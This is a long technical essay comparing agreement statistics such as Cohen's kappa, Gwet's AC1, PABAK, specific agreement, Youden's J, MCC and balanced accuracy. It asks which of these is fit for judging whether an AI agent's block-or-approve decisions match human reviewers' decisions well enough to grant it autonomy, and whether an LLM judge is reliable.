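Gwet regards the paradoxes as faults that statisticians must repair. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes long-standing unhappiness among clinicians and researchers, who find it counterintuitive that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Other statisticians defend kappa because they think it measures something useful and that its critics want it to measure something else.

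Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables support the critics less than their fame suggests. Raw agreement is the same within each pair of tables, but how well the raters tell yes from no differs. Suppose the second rater is the human and the first is an agent being tested. In the even table, the agent says no to 45 of the 54 cases where the human says no, or 83%. In the mostly-yes table, it says no to 5 of 15, or 33%. An organisation that cared about the rarer answer would want the agent in the mostly-yes table to score much lower, as it does on kappa.

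The second paradox looks even less like a fault when analyzed the same way. In both tables, the agent says yes to half of the cases where the human says no. When its totals are similar to the human's, it says yes to 64% of the cases where the human says yes, compared with 83% when the totals differ. The agent with the higher kappa is therefore better at telling the cases apart, even though its totals are further from the human's.

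Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006), in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen’s Kappa*, defend this behaviour on more general grounds. Two raters with different answering habits are less likely to agree by luck, so the same amount of agreement is stronger evidence of something other than luck. They think an agreement index *should* rise as the raters' habits diverge if raw agreement stays the same, and the index they propose to replace kappa does so.

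The complaint about the three streams is harder to answer because the agent's ability is constant and only the population changes. Gwet illustrates it with two raters who each classify 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases correctly. They agree on 82% of cases whatever the prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the cases are positive, 0.25 when 5% are, and 0.07 when 1% are. If every case is positive, kappa is 0, although both raters still classify 90% of them correctly. Gwet argues that, by common sense, accurate raters should score high whether the condition is rare or common.

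Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, had already considered a similar example and drawn a different conclusion. If 5% of patients have a disease, two diagnoses that are each 95% accurate for patients with and without it have a kappa of 0.448. Kraemer agreed that such a value reflects "not error, but low prevalence" and doubted that many medical tests could do better. But she did not think this made kappa wrong. In her account, kappa measures how well an observation distinguishes between people in a given population, so it can be low even for a good observer if those people hardly differ.

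Suppose a doctor diagnoses one patient as positive and another as negative, and both patients then see a second doctor drawn from the same pool. In her model, kappa is the difference between the two patients' chances of a positive diagnosis from the second doctor. In the 5% example, the first patient has a 50% chance and the second about 5%. The first patient's chance is only 50%, even though both doctors are very accurate, because healthy patients are so numerous that false alarms among them equal the true cases.

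The loss also affects studies that compare a measurement, such as a hormone level, between patients with and without a diagnosis. In Kraemer's model, errors in diagnosis shrink the observed difference to kappa times the true difference. In the 5% example, researchers would see less than half of the true difference.

The human agrees with only 80 of the agent's 476 blocks (17%) on the stream where the human blocks 1% of cases, but with 83% on the stream where the human blocks 20%. Someone reviewing the agent's blocks would find the first stream far more tedious and might soon stop paying attention. A low kappa is a reasonable warning of this, even though the agent's catch rate and false-block rate are the same on both streams.

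Kappa measures how closely the agent's blocks match the human's on a given population. If the organisation ran the agent on a million cases from the 1% stream, it would have 10,000 human blocks and would know the agent's catch rate very precisely, but kappa would still be 0.27. Some people defend kappa by arguing that a stream with few rare cases provides little evidence about whether the agent can recognise them. That is true of small samples, and a confidence interval would show it, but it does not explain a low kappa.

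### Whether the raters are known to be competent

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes about the raters. Xie objects to kappa being 0 whenever one rater gives every item the same answer. Kraemer and two colleagues wrote in 2004 that this result is not a flaw, because either the raters are failing to detect differences among the patients or the patients do not differ. Xie finds this unconvincing because one would expect some reliability when two professionally qualified raters agree on 70%, 80% or 90% of items.

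Xie's argument is reasonable for two experienced radiologists, because their training is still evidence that they can recognise a tumour after a month of seeing only healthy patients. An organisation has no comparable evidence about an agent at an autonomy gate, since the gate is there to test whether the agent is competent. A coefficient that rewarded Agent A for its raw agreement would therefore be useless to the organisation. Gwet's example has the same limitation, because it assumes raters who are known to be 90% accurate, while the organisation is trying to find out how accurate the agent is.

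Still, the critics are right that nobody can judge an agent's ability from the size of its kappa. Kraemer's account, in which kappa depends on both the observer and the population, does not justify a fixed cut-off. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, shows that kappa depends on how raters decide as well as on the base rate. In one of his models, raters recognise half of the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones with certainty, and guess on the others. Kappa then lies between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on the base rate. In another, raters have a 50% chance of recognising each positive case and an 80% chance of recognising each negative one, and kappa never exceeds 0.10. The difference arises because raters in the first model always agree on the clear cases, while those in the second can err on any case, independently of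 each other.

Guggenmoos-Holzmann shows that kappa can also be too high. In her model, a rater is sure about some cases and guesses on the rest, and kappa equals the share of sure cases only if guesses are positive as often as sure answers are. She tested this on 70 prostate biopsies that one pathologist examined three times for cancer. Kappa was 0.79. In a model where guesses could have a different positive rate, the estimated share of sure cases was 0.65. The standard error was 0.20, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the data fitted poorly with Cohen's assumption that the two rates are equal.

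Uebersax concludes that testing whether kappa differs from 0 can be useful, but that its size is not comparable across base rates or kinds of decision. For a gate, this test is worth keeping because a kappa clearly above 0 rules out an agent that ignores the content of the cases. A single pass mark for several streams is not defensible. An organisation willing to accept an 80% catch rate and a 4% false-block rate could set separate marks of 0.77, 0.60 and 0.27 for the three streams. But it would have to choose those two rates before calculating the marks, and it would do better to measure the rates directly.

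## Gwet's AC1 and other coefficients for skewed data

Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, to remedy the low kappas that can occur despite high agreement. It has the same form as kappa, but its p_e shrinks as one action comes to dominate, so high raw agreement on a skewed stream gives a high score. Yearly citations of his main article on the coefficient rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021 (Vach and Gerke, 2023, *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*), and researchers who compare language models with human judges have begun to use AC1.

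On the invented stream, AC1 is 0.947 for Agent A, which approves everything, and 0.943 for Agent B, which catches 40 of the 50 cases a person would block. The scores are nearly equal because AC1 is based on an assumption that is reasonable for two experts but not for an untested agent.

### Deriving AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet assumes that raters know the answer to some cases and guess on the rest, and that two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Kappa's p_e doesn't limit chance agreement to those cases, because it is calculated by shuffling all 1,000 of the agent's decisions.

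AC1 estimates how often raters agree on the cases that remain after removing those on which they agreed by guessing. This share has to be estimated because an analyst can't see which answers were guesses. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* argues that AC1 comes closer to Cohen's own description of kappa than kappa does.

Guesses can't be observed, so Gwet estimates chance agreement by multiplying the probability that at least one rater guesses on a case by the probability that the raters agree when that happens.

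Gwet sets the second probability at 1/2 because he assumes that a guess is equally likely to pick either action. A guessing agent then matches the human half the time, whatever the human chose and whether or not the human was also guessing.

For the first he looks at how evenly the answers divide. Let π be the average of the two parties' block rates. The variance of a single decision is π(1 − π), which is largest, at 1/4, when the two actions are equally common. Pure guessing would produce that even split. Gwet divides the actual variance by the largest possible one, which gives 4π(1 − π), and uses the result as the share of cases on which someone guessed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

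p_e = 1/2 × 4π(1 − π) = 2π(1 − π)

which never exceeds 0.5, whereas kappa's p_e can come close to 1.

The last step is the weakest, because an even split can come from guessing or from a stream in which half the cases deserve a block. Gwet argues only that an even split suggests guessing when one answer is known to be rare, but the formula applies to every stream. Suppose an agent and Claude Code's users each reject 39% of plans. The formula then implies that someone is guessing on 95% of them. If both reject 3% of permission prompts, it implies that someone is guessing on only 12%. This is probably backwards, because Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission prompts by reflex. A user who approves without reading gives very one-sided answers, which the formula treats as a sign of knowledge. AgreeStat makes the same assumption when it says that if every case goes into one category,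 "the raters must know what they are doing".

### Gwet's example

Gwet illustrates the need for a new coefficient with two raters who judge whether a trait is present in 125 people.

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: present | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: absent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The raters agree on 94.4% of people. Kappa is −0.02 and Scott's pi is −0.03. The average rate of "absent" is 0.028, so p_e for AC1 is 2 × 0.028 × 0.972 = 0.054 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet thinks these raters should have high reliability and that a negative score is counterintuitive.

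The two raters are reliable in the sense that they usually give the same answer about a person in this group. That may be good enough for a survey that only needs a rough count of people with the trait. But whenever one of them answered "absent", which happened for seven people, the other disagreed.

If Rater B is the human, Rater A is the agent and "absent" means "block", then the agent missed all five cases the human blocked and needlessly blocked two others. Replacing the agent with a program that always answers "present" would raise agreement to 96% and AC1 to 0.96.

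The table contains almost no evidence that either rater can recognise the rarer answer, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.94 alone. Seven disputed cases are too few to prove that Rater A is incompetent.

### More than two actions

With q possible actions, a guess matches the other party's choice 1/q of the time. The estimate of how often someone guesses also changes, and the two together give

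p_e = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + … + π_q(1 − π_q)]/(q − 1)

where each π is the average rate at which the two parties use one action. The largest possible value is 1/q.

In the refund example used for weighted kappa, the agent and the human approve 81% of cases on average, escalate 12% and refuse 7%. The terms in the bracket add up to 0.325, so p_e is 0.162. They agree on 86 of the 100 cases, which gives an AC1 of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for ordinary kappa.

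AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. It gives partial credit for near misses, such as escalating a refund that the human refused. As with weighted kappa, it matters who chooses the weights and why.

Both AC1 and AC2 depend on how many actions are on the list of possible actions, including any that nobody uses. Hoek and Scholman's *Evaluating discourse annotation* gives an example in which two coders sort 120 items into two equally common categories and agree on 100. Kappa and AC1 are both 0.67. Adding a third category that neither coder uses leaves kappa at 0.67 but raises AC1 to 0.78.

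Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, found a larger effect when three people marked four news sentences for 31 possible kinds of bias. Nobody chose 20 of the 31. Dropping those 20 from the calculation cut AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, while a kappa-type coefficient stayed at 0.23. An organisation could therefore raise its agent's AC1 by adding an option that neither the agent nor the staff ever chose, such as "refer to the legal department".

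### PABAK and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient

The Brennan–Prediger coefficient keeps p_e from growing on skewed data more simply, by fixing it in advance at 1/q, the agreement an agent would reach by choosing among the q actions with equal probability. With two actions, p_e is 1/2 and the coefficient reduces to PABAK, the 2p_o − 1 in Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's equation for kappa. Gwet calls it the G-index, after a 1964 proposal by Holley and Guilford.

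PABAK therefore compares an agent with a coin toss, which few organisations need to rule out. They have more reason to worry about an agent that approves everything. On Claude Code's data, such an agent would have a PABAK of 0.94 for permission prompts and 0.22 for plans.

Because PABAK depends only on raw agreement, a gate that requires a PABAK of 0.90 simply requires 95% raw agreement, and Agents A, B and C would all pass it. Stating the threshold as 95% raw agreement would be clearer, since using PABAK implies a correction that the gate doesn't make. At the same 95% raw agreement, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient rises with the number of listed actions, from 0.925 for three to 0.944 for ten.

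### The three agents in reverse order

AC1 does separate the three agents, in the wrong order.

| | Human blocks caught | Needless blocks | Cases with a guess, by Gwet's formula | p_e | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 of 50 | 0 | 9.8% | 0.049 | 0.947 | 0 |
| Agent C | 10 of 50 | 10 | 13.5% | 0.068 | 0.946 | 0.26 |
| Agent B | 40 of 50 | 40 | 24.3% | 0.122 | 0.943 | 0.59 |

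All three agents have the same raw agreement, so their AC1 order depends only on p_e. Each block an agent makes, warranted or not, brings the answers closer to an even split and so raises p_e. Agent A, which never looks at a case, has the lowest p_e and therefore the highest AC1. An agent that caught all 50 warranted blocks but also made 50 needless ones would have an AC1 of 0.942, the lowest of the four.

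The gaps are tiny, and a difference of 0.004 is no basis for choosing between agents. The more serious problem is that a gate set at 0.90 would pass all of them. Still, the order shows that the correction favors always approving. If people approve more than half of the cases, that policy has the smallest p_e that any agent can have. Another agent can therefore beat it on AC1 only if it also has higher raw agreement, and even that may not be enough. Agent B, with its 40 needless blocks, would have to catch 45 of the 50 cases before its AC1 exceeded that of an agent that catches none.

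The effect is easier to see in less skewed data. Hoek and Scholman compare three tables in which two coders agree on 100 of 120 items.

| Items both coders put in the first category | Items both put in the second | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 100 | −0.09 | 0.80 |

AC1 is highest for the table in which the coders never agree on the first category. Hoek and Scholman concede that this is counterintuitive, but they otherwise find AC1 promising for their field, in which coders label how sentences relate to each other.

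### High scores for random decisions

Suppose an agent approves 95% of cases at random, and the human also approves 95%. They both approve 90.25% of cases and both block 0.25%, so raw agreement is 90.5%. The average block rate is 0.05, which makes p_e 0.095. AC1 is then

(0.905 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.895

Kappa is 0, as it should be for an agent whose decisions have nothing to do with the cases.

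Vach and Gerke explain why this happens. If two raters each block a share π of cases independently, the probability that the first blocks and the second approves is π(1 − π), and the reverse is equally likely. They therefore disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), which is AC1's p_e, the term Gwet calls chance agreement. So AC1 compares observed agreement with the disagreement expected from independent raters, whereas kappa compares it with their expected agreement.

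On a skewed stream, independent raters seldom disagree, so there is little to subtract. For random decisions at equal block rates, AC1 works out as

(1 − 4π(1 − π))/(1 − 2π(1 − π))

This is 0 when π is 50%, 0.53 at 20%, 0.895 at 5% and 0.98 at 1%. Menzner and Leidner found the same pattern in simulations where annotators ignored the items and applied each label 20% of the time. AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while the kappa-type coefficient stayed within 0.01 of zero.

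AC1 can be high even when two raters disagree as much as their rates of yes and no allow. In an example from Vach and Gerke, each rater says yes to 90% of cases, and they never say no to the same case. They disagree only on the 20% of cases where one of them says no, so they agree on the other 80%. Their AC1 is 0.76 and their kappa is −0.11.

The invented stream gives a more extreme result. If an agent blocks 50 of the 1,000 cases and the human approved all 50, its AC1 is 0.89. If it picked its 50 at random, its AC1 would average about 0.895, and if it picked the same 50 as the human, its AC1 would be 1. Random choice therefore scores almost as low as an agent that blocks 50 cases can, which a manager who hears "0.9 out of 1" will not realize.

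Menzner and Leidner recommend publishing the lowest score the raters could have received, given how often they used each label. For the news sentences in their example, AC1 was 0.90 and could not have been below 0.83.

Small batches cause a further problem because they may contain no human blocks. If the agent approves everything in such a batch, p_o is 1 and p_e is 0, so its AC1 is a perfect 1. Kappa is undefined in this case, so the organisation can at least see that the batch provides no evidence about blocks.

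Vach and Gerke therefore object to applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, since the random agent's agreement would count as "almost perfect". They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own labels, but they find it odd to compare an agreement rate with an expected disagreement rate at all.

### The case for AC1

AC1's supporters have evidence that it is stable. Gwet ran simulations in which 95% of people had a trait and each rater guessed by coin toss on a set share of cases and answered the rest correctly. He drew 500 samples at each of four sizes, from 20 to 100 people. When both raters guessed on 5% of cases, AC1 was on average less than 1% below the true reliability, and kappa was 32% to 39% below it.

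AC1 also varied much less from sample to sample. With 100 people per sample, its standard deviation was about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa. With 20 people, the standard deviations were about 0.06 for AC1 and 0.39 for kappa.

Vach and Gerke dismiss the first result because the simulation's "true reliability" is the quantity Gwet defined to derive AC1. They find it unsurprising that AC1 comes closer to this quantity than kappa, which measures something else.

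The second result is harder to dismiss, and a simulation by Konstantinidis and colleagues, which Menzner and Leidner cite, found the same advantage with several raters. But AC1 is steady on skewed data largely because a handful of rare cases hardly affects it, whereas those cases change kappa a great deal. A sample of 100 cases from the invented stream would contain about five that a human blocked, too few to show how well an agent recognises such cases. A reader who saw only a narrow interval around AC1 would miss that shortage.

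Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, ran a larger test of stability, simulating eight raters who scored 100 items from 1 to 9. They held the closeness of the raters' scores fixed and changed how the items were spread along the scale. Across five degrees of closeness, AC2 changed by 0.05 to 0.13, while Fleiss's kappa changed by 0.35 to 0.65. They recommend AC2 and a weighted Brennan–Prediger coefficient, because readers can learn little about the raters from a coefficient that depends so heavily on the items.

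They also simulated raters who paid no attention to the items, and the kappa family more consistently scored these raters near zero. The inattentive raters spread their scores evenly over the scale, just as Gwet's guessing raters tossed a fair coin. Neither simulation included a rater who ignores the case and picks the popular answer. An autonomy gate most needs to detect that kind of rater, so the good results for AC1 and AC2 don't carry over to gates.

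The same gap appears in studies of real raters. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) reports on 67 patients at a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Two clinicians interviewed each patient four to six weeks apart and recorded whether the patient had each of 12 personality disorders. The analysis covered four pairs of interviewers, giving 48 comparisons, in which AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1 and kappa from 0 to 1. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, concludes that AC1 is superior because it stayed close to the percentage of agreement and changed little with how common a disorder was.

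In four of the 48 comparisons, kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. In each of these, one interviewer diagnosed the disorder in one patient and the other diagnosed it in none. The second interviewer's answers look exactly like Agent A's. We have reason to trust the clinicians because of their two days of training and practice on videotaped interviews, but not because of their answers on eight or ten patients. In ten other comparisons, neither interviewer diagnosed anyone, and the article reports both coefficients as 1.

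Average AC1 was 0.953, close to the average agreement of 96.6%. That closeness is a strange advantage for a coefficient meant to correct the percentage of agreement, because a reader who already knew the percentage learned very little from AC1.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends always using AC1, but it also contains the best counterexample to that advice. In the study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, all three agreed for 84% of trials. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Nearly all trials randomise individuals, so AC1 may well be the better guide to the evaluators' competence on this question.

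The evaluators also classified each trial's design as parallel, crossover or factorial, and again put most trials in one category, parallel. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. But Zec and colleagues explain that on this question the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from parallel ones. They chose parallel so often partly for that reason, and this partly explains the high AC1.

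### Language models as judges

Some researchers who label data with language models use AC1 because their labels are often skewed. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had models label 128 messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, for eight tactics, such as apologising or reassuring. Three experts labelled the same messages, and the average AC1 between them was 0.68. Agreement between models and experts was moderate on average and higher for apologies and compliments.

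Li and colleagues judge the scores by two thresholds, 0.61 for "moderate" and 0.80 for "substantial". These are a little stricter than Landis and Koch's labels, but they have the same weakness when applied to AC1. If experts found an apology in 5% of messages, a model that never found one would score 0.947, well above both thresholds. The scores for each tactic would be more convincing if the paper also reported how many messages both the model and the experts found it in.

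*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) uses AC1 as its main measure of whether models and people agree on whether a document is relevant to a search. People had marked 27% of the documents as relevant in one collection and 15% in the other. Mohtadi and Demartini grouped similar query-document pairs into clusters and calculated agreement within each. In the many clusters that contained almost only one label, kappa fell towards zero, but they judged that AC1 remained informative.

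They then used differences in AC1 between clusters to find queries on which a model's judgement was unstable. One warning sign was a query with an AC1 above 0.8 in one cluster and below 0.2 in another. These differences can locate disagreements, but a high score is weak evidence of good judgement in a cluster where one answer dominates. A model that called every document irrelevant without judging any of them would have an AC1 of 0.98 in a cluster where people found 2% of documents relevant, and 0.20 in one where they found half relevant.

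Menzner and Leidner take a more cautious approach, which suits a gate better. Since zero means something different on each coefficient, they advise choosing the main one in advance and reporting the others alongside it as a check. Otherwise, an organisation could calculate kappa and switch to AC1 because it dislikes the result.

### When guesses don't split evenly

The assumption that uninformed answers divide evenly between the actions fails for an agent. Grove and colleagues had already questioned it for doctors in 1981, when they suggested that an unsure diagnostician might guess in proportion to how often they usually make each diagnosis. AgreeStat rejects this suggestion, arguing that a rater who thinks one category is more likely should choose it, and that such a choice is not random.

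This reply is fair when both raters are careful. A radiologist who decides that a faint shadow is probably harmless bases that decision on both what she saw and what she knows about shadows. If two such radiologists call 95% of scans normal, the most likely explanation is that about 95% of the scans are normal.

An agent may instead have learned only that "approve" is nearly always the expected answer. Its choice is not random by this definition either. Gwet's model divides all answers into random and certain ones and treats the certain ones as correct, so under the model Agent A counts as an expert that never guesses.

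Aickin's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, avoids this assumption. Aickin proposed it in 1990 as the share of all cases on which two raters agree for a reason and not by luck. He divided cases into easy ones, on which the raters always agree, and hard ones, on which they answer independently. He then estimated from the data how often each rater gives each answer on the hard cases. His coefficient is 0.85 for Agent B and 0.75 for Agent C, which at least ranks the two agents correctly.

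Aickin's alpha has no definite value for Agent A, because any value from 0 to 0.95 fits the table equally well. The agent may understand the 950 cases it approved correctly but not the other 50, or it may understand none of them and approve by habit. To produce a single value, Aickin's procedure adds one imaginary case, divided evenly among the cells of the table. This gives Agent A a score of 0.73, but that score depends heavily on the imaginary case.

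Agent A never blocks, so no formula can determine from its table whether it can tell a bad case from a good one. AC1 scores the agent as if it can, while kappa scores it as if it can't, which is the safer default before granting autonomy. To find out, the organisation has to look at enough cases that people blocked and count how many the agent also blocked, and once it has that count, it has little use for AC1.

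## Separate error rates for each action, and their costs

An evaluator can count how many of the human's blocks an agent shares without a theory of chance or guessing. The only decision is what to divide the count by, which determines what the resulting rate measures.

### Rates for each action

The catch rate is the share of the human's blocks that the agent also makes, or a/(a + c) in the two-by-two table. Doctors call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false-block rate is the share of the human's approvals that the agent blocks, or b/(b + d).

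Agent B's catch rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-block rate is 40/950, or 4.2%. Agent C's rates are 20% and 1.1%. Agent A's are both 0.

Neither rate is useful without the other, because an agent that blocks everything has a catch rate of 100% and one that approves everything has a false-block rate of 0. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites a study by Matsui and colleagues that used language models to screen papers for literature reviews, where the rare action is keeping a paper. In one review, GPT-3.5 came close to keeping everything, with 95.8% of the relevant papers kept but also 88.4% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-4 kept 87.5% of the relevant papers and only 14.5% of the irrelevant ones.

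Two other rates use the agent's decisions as the denominator. Precision is the share of the agent's blocks that the human also blocked, a/(a + b). It is 50% for both Agent B and Agent C, although Agent C misses four times as many cases. The corresponding error rate for approvals is the share of the agent's approvals that the human would have blocked, c/(c + d). It is 5% for Agent A, 1.1% for Agent B and 4.1% for Agent C.

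Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider rates of this second kind more relevant to clinicians, who know what a model predicted but not yet whether the patient is ill. A manager reviewing a payment that an agent has approved is in the same position. But these rates depend heavily on the base rate. Agent C's 4.1% is only slightly lower than the 5% that a program would get by never blocking anything.

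The catch rate and false-block rate are the better pair to record. Together with the base rate and the number of cases, they are enough to rebuild the whole table (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*). They also help an organisation estimate precision on a new stream. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives this estimate as the catch rate times the expected base rate, divided by how often the agent blocks. The estimate holds only if the catch rate is the same on the new stream.

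### Specific agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein responded to the paradoxes of kappa by proposing two indexes instead of one. Specific agreement on blocks is twice the number of shared blocks divided by the number of blocks the two parties made in total, 2a/(2a + b + c). Specific agreement on approvals is the same calculation with approvals instead of blocks.

| | Shared blocks | Blocks by both parties | Specific agreement on blocks | Specific agreement on approvals |
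|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Agent B | 40 | 130 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Agent C | 10 | 70 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Raw agreement is a weighted average of these two indexes, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) show in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. The weights are the shares of all decisions that are blocks and approvals. For Agent B, blocks make up only 6.5% of the 2,000 decisions, so its agreement of 0.62 on blocks barely affects its raw agreement of 95%.

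*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares the two indexes to sensitivity and specificity. The comparison is loose, because specific agreement treats the two parties alike and so doesn't distinguish missed blocks from needless ones. An agent that catches 24 of the 50 cases a person would have stopped, and makes 4 needless blocks, has a specific agreement of 48/78 on blocks. That is the same as Agent B's, and its specific agreement on approvals is slightly higher, at 0.98. But it lets through 26 of the 50 cases, while Agent B lets through 10.

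Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a single number, Bangdiwala's B-statistic. It is (a² + d²) divided by the sum of the product of the two parties' block totals and the product of their approval totals. The statistic is 0.950 for Agent A, 0.948 for Agent C and 0.945 for Agent B, the same reversed order as AC1 gives.

Machine-learning researchers call specific agreement on the rarer class the F1 score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) reports that, among systems that make the same number of errors, F1 is higher for the one that makes more positive decisions, whether or not they are correct. Agents A, B and C make 50 errors each, so the more often an agent blocks, the higher its F1. Leaning towards blocking is often sensible for a gate, but the organisation should choose how far to lean.

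### Youden's J, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Researchers who want one number usually combine the catch rate and false-block rate. Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false-block rate, is 0.76 for Agent B. Youden proposed it in 1950, but Peirce had introduced the same index in 1884, the year of Finley's tornado forecasts. Those forecasts had a J of 0.52, compared with 0 for always forecasting "no tornado".

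Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of human approvals that the agent also approved. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks agents in the same order as J. Agent B's balanced accuracy is 0.88 and Agent A's is 0.50. J is safer to show a manager, who could easily mistake 0.50 for partial success, because Agent A's J is 0.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the two parties' decisions, with each block coded as 1 and each approval as 0:

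MCC = (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

It is 0.61 for Agent B. For Agent A the formula gives 0/0, which analysts by convention treat as 0.

The base rate affects these measures differently. The table uses an agent with an 80% catch rate and a 4% false-block rate on the three streams where kappa was 0.77, 0.60 and 0.27.

| Human blocks | J | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Precision | Specific agreement on blocks |
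|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 83% | 0.82 |
| 5% of cases | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 51% | 0.62 |
| 1% of cases | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.28 |

J and balanced accuracy stay constant because they depend only on the two error rates. MCC is J multiplied by √[h(1 − h)/(g(1 − g))], where h and g are the human's and the agent's block rates. That factor shrinks from the first stream to the third, so MCC falls much as kappa does.

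Chicco and colleagues prefer MCC because it is high only when an agent does well on both actions and most of its blocks and approvals are right. Ferrer objects that when two systems have the same J, the one with more lopsided decisions gets the higher MCC. On the invented stream, an agent that catches 30 of the 50 cases and never blocks needlessly has an MCC of 0.77 and a J of 0.60, while Agent B has an MCC of 0.61 and a J of 0.76. The two measures therefore rank the agents in opposite order. The decisions alone can't show which agent is better, because that depends on how much worse a missed block is than a needless one.

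A reader also can't compare the values of different coefficients. Huotala and colleagues found that language models screening papers had an average AC1 of 0.83 with each other, while eight recent models averaged an MCC of 0.365 against the benchmark's labels. AC1 tends to be high whenever one answer dominates, so these two numbers don't establish that the models agree with each other far more than with the labels, though that may be true.

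### An argument for balanced accuracy

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) make a detailed case for using balanced accuracy to choose a judge, a model that reads other models' responses and flags those that break a rule. Developers use these judges to compare how often models break the rule.

Suppose a model breaks the rule in a share x of its responses, and the judge has a catch rate s and a false-alarm rate f. The judge will flag a share

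y = sx + f(1 − x)

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, their flagged rates differ by (s − f)Δx, which is J times the true difference. A judge with a higher J therefore shrinks differences between models less.

Their first example has two judges and 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% break the rule.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
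| First judge | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Second judge | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The second judge has higher accuracy (raw agreement with the labels) and a higher F1, but Collot and colleagues consider the first judge the right choice. If two models break the rule in 5% and 10% of responses, the first judge would flag about 17.6% and 20.6%, a difference of 3.1 points before rounding. The second would flag about 10.0% and 12.4%, a difference of 2.5 points before rounding.

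This argument is correct about the average difference but ignores sampling noise. The first judge flags more responses, so its flagged rates vary more from sample to sample. For these two models, the difference divided by its standard error is almost the same for both judges, so either judge would need about the same number of responses to detect it. Their MCCs are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.42, because MCC includes the variability of the judge's decisions and J doesn't.

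Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. They drew each judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, and each model's violation rate between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then checked how often choosing a judge by each measure, calculated on a separate labelled set, would have led to the best one.

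| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Average of F1 for both classes | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The average loss from using accuracy was more than twice as high when violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set as when the set was roughly balanced. The loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

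The margins would probably be smaller for judges people would seriously consider using. Because both rates were drawn uniformly, half of the simulated judges were worse than random, flagging acceptable responses at a higher rate than violations. Some of balanced accuracy's advantage may come from rejecting these judges. The simulation also didn't include kappa or MCC, so it isn't evidence that balanced accuracy beats either.

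The larger difficulty for a gate is that Collot and colleagues wanted to compare models, not let a judge act alone. A judge that wrongly flags 14.5% of acceptable responses is tolerable for comparing models because it adds similar numbers of false alarms to each model's total. An agent with the same false-block rate would stop 138 of the 950 legitimate cases on the invented stream, each with a customer waiting. Missed violations also matter less in a comparison, since nobody acts on a single verdict. Collot and colleagues advise inspecting the separate error rates and note that a safety team may put catching violations first.

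### Does known truth make chance correction irrelevant?

Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because "Correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known." They mean that kappa measures consistency between two fallible people, whereas a judge's labels can be checked against correct answers.

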